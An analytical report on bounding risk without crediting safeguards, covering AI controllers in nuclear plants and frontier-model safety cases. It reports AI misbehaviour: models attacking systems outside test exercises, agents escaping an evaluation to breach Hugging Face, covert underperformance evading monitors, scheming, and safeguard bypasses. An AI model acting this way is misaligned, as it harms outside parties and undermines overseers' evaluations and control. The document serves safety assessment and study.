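If the AI controller stops sending signals, a spring opens the valve and the equipment stays cool. If the controller wrongly closes the valve, it creates a demand on the trip. The analyst needs the number of such demands per year, which can't be found by setting the controller's probability of failure to 1. If the equipment takes a day to restart, the controller could cause up to 365 shutdowns a year, for a risk of 365 × 10⁻⁷, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 37 times a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

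A conventional circuit could disconnect the AI controller after its first shutdown and keep it disconnected for a year. The controller would then add about 10⁻⁷ accidents a year. This calculation takes credit for the circuit, so the engineers need evidence that it works.

Engineers also have to check that the trip can cope with what the controller does. The trip's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might come from tests in which the temperature rose slowly. If the AI slams the valve shut, the equipment could exceed its limit in 5 seconds, while the trip takes 10. The trip would then be too late every time, and even one such event a year would give a risk of 10⁻³. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve partly open and a damper that slows its movement could restore the test conditions.

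The worst behaviour might not trigger the trip. A controller could keep the temperature one degree below the trip setting for months and gradually weaken the pipes. An analysis that counts only shutdowns would miss this damage.

The three regulators note that identical controllers at several sites could also fail together. If ten reactors shut down at once, the electricity grid might fail, cutting off the normal power supply to their cooling pumps. An analyst who studied each site separately could wrongly treat grid failure as independent of controller failure.

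### Making the worst output tolerable

Engineers can sometimes build the plant so that even the AI's worst output does little harm. One use of AI that ONR considered in 2023 was a robot that handles highly radioactive material in a glovebox, a sealed container that people reach into through built-in gloves. The main proposal was to replace the glovebox with a container that could withstand any force the robot arm might exert in a fault. Another option was to give the robot a weaker arm. Either change reduces the harm if the argument about the AI is wrong, so the safety case can tolerate more doubt about that argument.

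But a strong container limits only one kind of harm. The robot may hold tools, which can concentrate its force on a small area. Participants also asked whether the robot could start a nuclear chain reaction by changing the shape of the material or bringing in a substance that slows neutrons. A thicker wall would not prevent that, so the engineers would have to limit the amount of material or what the robot can bring near it.

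In a waste-sorting system from ONR's 2026 exercise, an AI model picks out certain items by sight, and a separate gamma detector measures their radioactivity. The model currently detects about 80 per cent of the items it should find. The detector guards against wrong picks but not misses, because it checks only the items the model picks. If the design leaves unpicked items with the more radioactive waste, a miss only takes up expensive storage space, but if it leaves them with the less radioactive waste, a miss could send a dangerous item to the wrong store.

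The weld-inspection proposal is harder to support without credit for the AI, because the AI would take over part of a radiographer's work. The radiographer would review every radiograph in which the AI reported an actionable defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. Suppose he finds 90 per cent of the defects in the radiographs he sees, and checks 1 in 10 of the cleared ones. If the AI clears every defective weld, he misses 91 per cent of the defects, compared with 10 per cent if he checked every radiograph.

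A safety case can therefore often take no credit for an AI component that is added to existing protections, but a component that replaces a protection leaves a gap if it fails. The company could have the radiographer keep checking every weld, but then the AI would save him no work. Otherwise it has to take credit for the AI's detection rate or rely on later protections against a leaking weld. ONR found no fundamental reason why either the weld or the waste proposal would be incompatible with British regulation, but it left open whether they would meet the safety requirements, which would depend on the detailed designs.

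### Handing over to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, an AI controller operates the plant until a monitor detects that the plant is approaching a limit. A simple, verified controller then takes over and brings the plant to a safe state. The safety case takes credit for the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not for the AI.

The monitor has to act before the limit, because detection and recovery take time. Suppose that a vessel must stay below 350 °C and that the AI can raise its temperature by at most 2 °C a second. Detection and switching take 4 seconds. The temperature then rises by up to 12 °C more before the simple controller can reverse it, and the thermometer may read 3 °C too low. The switch must therefore happen at a reading of

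350 − (2 × 4) − 12 − 3 = 327 °C.

If the process works well only above 330 °C, the AI controller is useless in this plant. Cutting the delay to 1 second would raise the switching point to 333 °C. Adelard describes the general problem as finding operating limits that keep the system both safe and effective, which gets harder as the number of variables grows.

The calculation assumes that engineers know how fast the AI can raise the temperature, that the simple controller can recover from every state in which it might take over, and that the monitor can detect the danger in time. The last assumption is reasonable for temperature, provided the AI's failure does not also affect the thermometer. It is much less reasonable for a robot that puts waste in the wrong box, because that mistake may not change any gauge reading.

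A monitor can instead check for inputs on which the AI is likely to fail. This is difficult when the inputs are complex, such as images in unusual light, because the monitor then has to learn from data which images are unusual. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such learned monitors, which have many of the same problems as the AI they protect against. Some AI models also output confidence scores, but Adelard says that engineers should not treat these as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations. Of these approaches, a monitor that compares measured temperatures or positions with fixed limits best suits an argument that gives learned components no credit.

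Adelard expects that a conventional controller can rarely do the AI's job, since the company would otherwise have used it from the start, so a person will usually have to take over. For safety, however, the backup only has to bring the plant to a safe state. ONR wants the system to do this automatically and give the operator enough time to decide what to do next, which works if stopping is safe. The company also has to count the shutdowns, because an overcautious monitor would put extra demands on other equipment.

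When there is more time, conventional software can check the AI's proposals before anyone uses them, for example by trying out a sequence of actions on a simulated plant. Adelard points out that a design tool could then be acceptable even with a very high failure rate, since it needs to produce only one good design among many bad ones. But the more bad designs it produces, the better the checker has to be. If the checker wrongly passes 1 unsafe design in 1,000 and the AI submits 10,000 unsafe designs, about ten will get through. An AI that searches for designs that the checker scores highly may also find the checker's errors more often than random proposals would.

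### Rules that assume a human or a conventional machine

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote, found that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that the guidance on applying them needed interpretation for AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported on the US NRC's response to a review that had identified potential gaps in 71 of the agency's regulatory guides. One category was "implied manual actions", where a guide appears to assume that a person will do something. If an AI system does it instead, a safety case might still take credit for a human check that no longer happens.

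The review recommended guidance on building fail-safe behaviour into safety systems and on testing for rare events. It also found that existing professional standards for AI did not readily fill the gaps. By September 2025, the NRC's working group preferred to write new guidance, starting with specific uses such as online monitoring, rather than revise the guides one by one or make new regulations.

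### Benefits that depend on the AI working

An argument that the plant would be safe if the AI always failed gives no reason to install the AI. Adelard observes that the same argument would justify a random number generator if every possible output were safe. To meet the British requirement that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, a nuclear operator also needs evidence that the AI is better than the conventional alternatives. The operator can bound the risk without giving the AI any credit and separately estimate its benefit realistically, as long as it does not use the estimated benefit to lower the bound.

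Some benefits remain even if the AI performs badly. A robot in a glovebox spares workers a dose of radiation because they are not there. The operator still has to subtract from the avoided dose any dose that workers receive when they recover a broken robot.

Other benefits disappear completely when the analysis gives the AI component no credit. *AI in nuclear operations*, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, describes an exercise about an AI system that would monitor many sensors for abnormal behaviour. The aims were to detect faults early and to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Suppose a plant normally stays 20 °C below a limit, and its owner wants to reduce the margin to 5 °C because the monitor would notice trouble. An analysis without credit has to assume a 5 °C margin and no working monitor, because a bound calculated with the 20 °C margin would not apply to the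 plant after the change.

The participants worked through a mock safety case for the system. According to *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026), they responded to the proposal for smaller margins by insisting on diverse and redundant barriers. For example, they suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model of the plant. They also wanted the AI to explain its conclusions, but the agency reports in *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* that they considered explanations alone insufficient when safety depends heavily on the result. Adelard is more pessimistic, saying that current methods do not reliably give operators correct and understandable explanations.

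ONR allows for taking more credit later. It suggests in its 2026 report that operators start with strict controls, record the AI's false positives and false negatives, and relax any controls that prove unnecessarily burdensome. In the waste-sorting system, the gamma detector could provide some of these records by revealing wrong picks, but someone would have to examine the unpicked waste to find what the AI had missed.

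### When nobody can list the effects

Engineers can handle a long list of outputs if they can find the worst one. A 16-bit signal has 65,536 possible values, but if a higher value always means more heat, they only have to analyse the highest. Sequences of outputs take more work, though a known limit on how fast the valve can move still bounds their effects.

Engineers cannot take this shortcut with a general-purpose AI agent that can write programs, run commands and send messages. With access to the plant's network, the agent might change the trip setting, alter a maintenance record, or persuade an engineer to do either. An analyst who assumed the worst would have to set the failure probability of every protection the agent could affect to 1, which could leave nothing to keep the risk below the threshold. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify everything a fully autonomous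 system might do. It expects such systems to be used only where they have no safety significance or where external constraints limit what they can do, as an enclosed space does for a robot. It recommends first developing assurance methods for AI with limited control.

Engineers could limit an AI agent to one output, a number that moves a cooling valve between its mechanical stops. They could then analyse the agent like any other controller, however capable it was. If they also let it write messages to the operators, their analysis would have to cover everything the operators might do on its advice.

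## Frontier models judged without their safeguards

A company that releases a general-purpose AI model can't list everything people will do with it, but it can argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a given harm, even if someone removes its refusals, filters and monitoring. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. It is a no-credit bound because the developer sets the safeguards' probability of failure to 1 and relies on the model's low capability to keep the risk acceptable.

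In the invented example, people try to misuse the AI model 2,000 times a year. Without credit for safeguards, its risk is 2,000 × q × 1 × 0.001 = 2q serious incidents a year, where q is the chance that the model can give useful help with an attempt. With a limit of 0.05 incidents a year, the inability argument succeeds if q is at most 0.025.

Clymer and colleagues describe three other kinds of argument. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing the harm but claims that restrictions and monitoring would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision makers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move through the others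 in that order as models became more powerful.

### From a feared attack to a test score

An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues set it out, has six premises:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those attacks.
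3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after evaluators fine-tune it to succeed.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the developer deploys it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding attacks, compared with real users and with the model.

Suppose the developer of the invented model fears that a gang with little technical skill will use it to shut down a hospital's computers. To succeed, the gang has to get into the network, take over an administrator's account and disable the backups. The evaluators only need to show that the model can't help with one of these steps, provided every version of the attack includes it. They choose the account takeover, build 120 varied simulated networks and start the model inside each one. If the model never succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound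 of 3/120 = 0.025 on q, and the risk is just within the limit.

That bound holds only if the simulated step is no harder than the real one. A model that fails a very hard task may still manage an easier attack, but evaluators might be tempted to choose such tasks because models fail them. The gang must also be unable to avoid the chosen step. If it could do enough damage from an ordinary employee's account, the 120 failures would not be evidence about the risk from that route.

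Clymer and colleagues expect the sixth premise to be difficult to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best software to build around a model. They suggest that developers either argue that improvements to this software will be small, or track the improvements and reassess the model. The first option relies on a forecast, and the second relies on someone noticing the improvements in time.

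A model's refusals can lower its measured capability even in an assessment meant to give no credit for safeguards, because a simple scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a correction. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, Astra scored 63.3 per cent, below OpenAI's threshold of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, Astra gained 16 questions and its score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. It accounts for what the model might have known when it refused, but not for what it might have answered with better prompting or tools.

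### An outside review of DeepMind's argument

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other. Then they checked its logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause severe harm, weighed the test evidence and wrote three arguments against the conclusion.

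DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation (situational awareness) to cause severe harm. From its tests, DeepMind concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Requiring both gives the argument some protection against error. If a reader is 90 per cent confident that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90 per cent confident that it lacks situational awareness, the chance that it has both is 1 per cent.

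The reviewers' most damaging objection is that severe harm may not require stealth. They point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty code it had released sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. In each case, a single harmful change got through the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

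Both examples were accidents, and Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike outage is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's assumption that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. If a model doesn't need exceptional stealth to cause such harm, the argument depends entirely on its lack of situational awareness, and the reader's 1 per cent doubt becomes 10 per cent. The same could happen if the model deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests, since both results would then be wrong. The reviewers found no proof that it had not.

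The stealth requirement also means that DeepMind's case takes credit for human oversight, because a model has to be stealthy only if somebody is watching it. The case is therefore not a pure no-credit bound, although its main claim is about what the model can't do. An analyst who withheld that credit would have to drop the stealth requirement. One of the reviewers' three counter-arguments is that DeepMind does not specify how the oversight works in practice. AI systems may also act faster and produce more output than people can check, and many copies may make the same mistake.

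DeepMind's paper also leaves the scope of the claim unclear. The claim covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant one research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software used around the world. They also could not tell whether the assured system included tools and long-term memory, or whether the case covered people misusing a scheming model. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.

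They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They judged that the tests weakly supported the claim that matters, which is that the model lacks those abilities in actual use. They gave no probabilities, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They also expected the claim to go out of date, since situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are trying to improve it.

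The review narrows DeepMind's conclusion but does not refute it, since nobody showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although it may have been only a research exercise. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. Some of their complaints are that the case departs from a notation and method that Bloomfield helped to develop, but their objections about stealth and scope do not depend on those complaints.

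### When a developer can no longer rule out the ability

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or, given only a goal, carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do either, but an inability argument fails once the developer cannot rule out the ability. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

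Part of the evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke the security of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

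An outside test gave a less alarming result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. According to OpenAI, that category had seven challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This evidence alone would not have let a developer keep the inability argument, because seven failures are too few to support a low bound. Even if the challenges were a random sample of hard targets, the 95 per cent upper bound on Astra's success rate would be about 35 per cent (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

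OpenAI still relies on an inability argument in biology and chemistry. It treats Astra as highly capable in these fields, but not as Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI tested for this with four proxy tasks. Where refusals might have hidden an ability, it used versions of the model that it had trained not to refuse.

| Proxy task | Best score reported for Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
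|---|---|---|
| predicting how well altered virus shells form | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| predicting which animal cells a virus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| predicting mutations in a virus of bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

All four scores are below their thresholds, but this does not make the argument a bounding one, because OpenAI says its evaluations give only a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound of 0.528 is compatible with a true ability of 0.65, which would be above the first threshold. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary and bases them on internal discussion and, for three of the four, a survey of 14 outside experts. A bounding argument would need a margin for more skilled users and evidence that a model below the thresholds could not provide the feared help.

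A test that OpenAI is retiring shows that a score can be a poor measure of ability. The task was to pick out the one protein in five that would bind to a target. Astra scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent, though it would be surprising if Astra were worse at biology in general. OpenAI also found that some intermediate versions could work out how many proteins were correct from a label in the test software, a flaw that could make scores overstate ability.

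Models can go from failing a test to always passing it in a single generation. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

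GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its success rate on this network at about 78 per cent. Repeated attacks on the same network are weak evidence of how many other networks the model could break.

AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities because the models might do better with better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper. But some test conditions made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, that AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections, and that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. The results are therefore a minimum for the network as AISI built it, but they could overstate what the models would achieve against a similar company with a security team.

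The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre draws a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. This matters for the risk estimate, but it can't support an inability argument, because the remaining protection would come from companies' security teams. A developer who counts on those teams is taking credit for a mitigation it doesn't control.

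According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards. That response may be correct, but it is a control argument.

### What a rate with the classifiers off can bound

AISI also tests how often a model misbehaves without some of its safeguards. Before Astra's release in September 2026, AISI put the model in simulations of difficult hacking exercises and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No real systems were at risk,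 because other language models simulated the results of every action.

The 29.2 per cent rate excludes the effect of the classifiers but includes the effect of Astra's own training, which remained in place. It also applies only to situations that AISI designed to resemble earlier incidents. In these situations, previous attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. To calculate a risk, an analyst also needs to know how often such situations arise. For a company whose agents handle a million tasks a day, a rate of 29.2 per cent would mean about 29 attacks a day before any safeguard intervenes if 1 in 10,000 tasks resembles AISI's tests, and about one a month if only 1 in 10 million does.

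Small changes to the situation can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. According to AISI figures in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 95 per cent upper bound on the second rate is about 1.3 per cent, but it applies only to runs with the clearer instructions, so a developer can't use it for customers who write vague ones.

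The model might also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation, which could have raised or lowered the rate. AISI considers this the main limitation of the results.

Another OpenAI test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI set traps around very difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would break into nearby infrastructure instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be accurate because the situations differed, so Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test puts no limit on its attack rate in AISI's simulations. OpenAI later added a note to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

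OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work comes closer to a rate that an analyst could use. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce the final turn of each. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none by Astra at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000, which would allow about 55 cases a day at a million tasks a day. The bound assumes that the monitor would have detected such a case and that customers' tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff.

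Tests without safeguards also depend on isolating the model. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

### Partial credit for safeguards

Suppose the hypothetical model improves until q is 0.5. Without credit for safeguards, the risk is 2 × 0.5 = 1 serious incident a year, twenty times the limit of 0.05. The developer can withhold the model, or take credit for safeguards that let through at most 5 per cent of dangerous attempts. To take credit, it needs a measurement of the safeguards' effect, evidence of some independence between the safeguard layers, and monitoring that shows whether the effect lasts.

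The measured effect depends heavily on who chooses the test requests. The table shows what failure rates from tests of Astra would imply for the invented model, whose risk without safeguards is 1.

| Test | Requests that got through | Invented model's incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's most serious biology requests | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| OpenAI's biology requests with both good and bad uses | 3.0% | 0.030 |
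| OpenAI's attempts to get round refusals on cyber requests | 8.5% | 0.085 |
| requests chosen by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation | 17.1% | 0.171 |

Two of the tests would justify releasing the invented model, and two would not. The rates measure different things, because OpenAI's biology tests covered the model's own refusals, while SecureBio tested a version with safeguards. When SecureBio assessed the previous model, it also noted that the answers that get through vary in how dangerous they are. Instead of simply using the lowest rate, a developer has to show that its test requests resemble those of determined attackers, or use a set that is at least as hard to block.

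Even an accurate success rate per request can understate an attacker's chance of success, because attackers can try again. If 8.5 per cent of requests get through and the results are independent, someone who sends 30 has a 93 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.915³⁰). OpenAI argues that a single answer matters less in biology, because an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. To claim credit for that, a developer has to measure how often attackers complete the whole sequence and whether account bans stop them first.

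Evaluators can also measure a safeguard by the effort it takes to defeat it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

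To convert hours into risk, the developer needs an uplift model, an estimate of how much more harm people can do with the AI than without it. This depends partly on how many people give up. Suppose that 2,000 people try to misuse the invented model each year, and that 1,800 of them would spend ten minutes getting round its safeguards but only 600 would spend seven hours. Raising the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours makes the safeguards about 40 times harder to defeat, but cuts successful bypasses only to a third. If everyone who could cause a serious incident is among the 600, the risk has not fallen. The risk from everyone else could also return to its old level if one of the 600 shared their method.

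A developer with several layers of safeguards will want to multiply their failure rates. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their errors are less correlated. Separate training gives good reason to expect some independence, but the developer still has to test the second layer on requests that have got past the first. If the first layer lets through 20 per cent, the second has to stop at least three-quarters of those to bring the combined rate down to the required 5 per cent. Stopping 11 out of 11 would establish this with 95 per cent confidence for a fixed kind of request. That test would not cover attackers who change their requests after seeing what the second layer blocks, so testers have to be allowed to adapt too.

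Monitoring can stop harm as it happens, in which case the developer takes credit for it as another safeguard, and it can reveal that other safeguards have weakened. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour by Astra reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause a conversation. But the monitor doesn't approve each step in advance, so damage may occur before it intervenes. Its coverage also varies between OpenAI's products. An analyst should give the monitor credit only for the products where it can intervene, and only for harms slow enough to interrupt.

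A monitor's record with one model may not carry over to the next. When OpenAI instructed models to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in tests of sabotage, where Astra almost never evaded the most sensitive one. So a developer might be able to justify credit for detecting sabotage but not for detecting deliberately poor test scores. Such scores, if undetected, could undermine the evidence for q.

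The no-credit figure still has a use after the developer starts taking credit. It becomes H, the risk if the argument about the safeguards is wrong. Suppose tests suggest that the safeguards of the invented model let through 2 per cent of dangerous attempts. The risk is then L = 0.02 if the argument is sound and H = 1 if the safeguards turn out not to work at all. With a limit of 0.05, the doubt can be at most

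(0.05 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.03, or about 1 in 33.

That may be achievable, but it becomes much harder for rarer and worse harms. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an event with at least 1,000 deaths had to be less likely than one in ten million per year. If the no-credit risk of such an event were 1 in 10,000 per year, the developer could accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for its safeguards was wrong, even if the safeguards worked perfectly whenever the argument was sound. As models become more capable, H rises and the permitted doubt shrinks, so evidence that was good enough for one model's safeguards may be too weak for its successor's.

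### Arguments that outsiders can attack

Some critics doubt that these documents should be called safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object to their late timing and reliance on testing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues go further, arguing that behavioral tests alone can't give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment, because the safety claim is about abilities inside the model that nobody can inspect. They also want evidence about how the company works, as aviation and nuclear regulators do.

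The events of August and September 2026 partly answer the complaint about timing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, paused some training for two weeks and introduced stricter isolation before the release. These are the kind of decisions about how to build the system that Feakins and colleagues say are missing. But the public has little way to judge whether they were enough. OpenAI's leaders based their decision on an internal safeguards report, and the system card contains only a summary of it, partly because the full version might help attackers.

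The objection to reliance on testing is harder to answer. An inability argument is most convincing when a model fails tasks far easier than the feared attack, because the conclusion can then hold even if the developer is wrong about a good deal. When the model is close to being able to carry out the attack, the argument needs a precise estimate of the model's best possible performance, which behavioural tests don't provide. The developer should then stop claiming inability, as OpenAI did for cyber capability before it had finished its tests.

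Writing the argument down lets other people find mistakes in it. DeepMind stated that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, so a reviewer could look for a severe harm that required no stealth and find one. If DeepMind had published only its test scores and a decision, reviewers would have had no such premise to challenge. But a formal structure can also make weak evidence look rigorous, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as paperwork instead of a way to understand the risk. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators also commission a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors be able to withdraw approval later.

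Such scrutiny needs time and access. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, and the reviewers had little contact with the company. They say that if they had been able to question the company throughout, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 2025, and they published their review in April 2026, when the model was at least ten months old.
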